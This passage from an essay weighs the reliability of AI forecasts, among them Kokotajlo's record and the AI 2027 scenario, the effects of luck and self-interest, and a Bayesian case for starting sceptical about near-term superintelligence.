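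Kokotajlo has the best-known record of successful AI forecasting. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a scenario of AI development up to 2026 in which he correctly predicted models reasoning in written steps, training runs costing $100 million and limits on chip exports. On most measures, AI has so far progressed more slowly than in his later scenario, *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, where the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then.

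### How much a record can prove

People remember Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario because it turned out well. If 100 people each published a scenario and each had a 2% chance of looking prescient by luck, the chance that at least one would do so is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Kokotajlo's success is harder to attribute to luck because he made many specific predictions, and he has graded his later ones in public. Still, a good five-year forecast of language models is limited evidence about superintelligence, which would require events unlike any he has predicted correctly. Simon's and Musk's failed forecasts are also famous examples, and nobody keeps a full list of the dull forecasts that were roughly right.

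The accuracy of a forecast depends as much on the question as on the forecaster. Forecasters badly underestimated AI in mathematics and programming, where scores are easy to check. The same advances in training caused many of these misses, so they aren't independent. Most forecasters, however, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. The record of underestimating AI on benchmarks is therefore a good reason to expect further surprises on benchmarks, but a weaker reason to expect sudden changes in hospitals or factories. Revenue is a partial exception, since customers pay for AI only if they expect it to be useful.

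Many forecasters also stand to gain from their predictions. AI companies need investors, and predicting superintelligence makes their shares more attractive. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, though he spoke to Patel as a private citizen, and Erdil works for Google DeepMind. The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI development, and short timelines make a pause more urgent. Sceptics known for doubting AI also have an interest in being right.

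Self-interest doesn't explain everything insiders say. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow it down. People who only wanted to promote their employers would hardly ask for that, which shows that many of the signatories are sincere. But sincere people can share a mistaken view, especially if they work together and see the same internal results.

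### The case for starting sceptical

Williams gives a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on anyone's record. Extraordinary changes are rare, so a claim that the largest and fastest transformation in history will happen within a few years should start with a low probability. Bayes' rule shows how evidence should then change it:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × strength of the evidence

If we count the agricultural and industrial revolutions as two comparable transformations in about 10,000 years, the chance that one begins in a given five-year period is about one in 1,000. Evidence that was 100 times more likely if a transformation were coming than if one weren't would raise this chance to only about 9%. The same evidence would raise a starting estimate of one in 20 to 84%.

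The forecast therefore depends heavily on the starting point, and history doesn't show which one is right. Counting all five-year periods equally gives the 2020s the same starting chance of transformation as the Bronze Age, when nobody had machines that could do research. A forecaster could instead look at how often AI has surpassed people at tasks that experts thought were decades away, and would then start much higher. But that record doesn't show how often society transforms soon after AI surpasses people at particular tasks.

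A low starting probability also counts heavily against Christiano's forecast of superintelligence within a year and the forecast of a century of technological progress in a decade. It counts much less against the panel's forecast that AI will outperform most professionals at desk work by the middle of the century, which doesn't require a sudden break with history. Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics but doesn't think their arguments are conclusive, even against the faster forecasts. He concludes that sceptics have to allow for being wrong, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.
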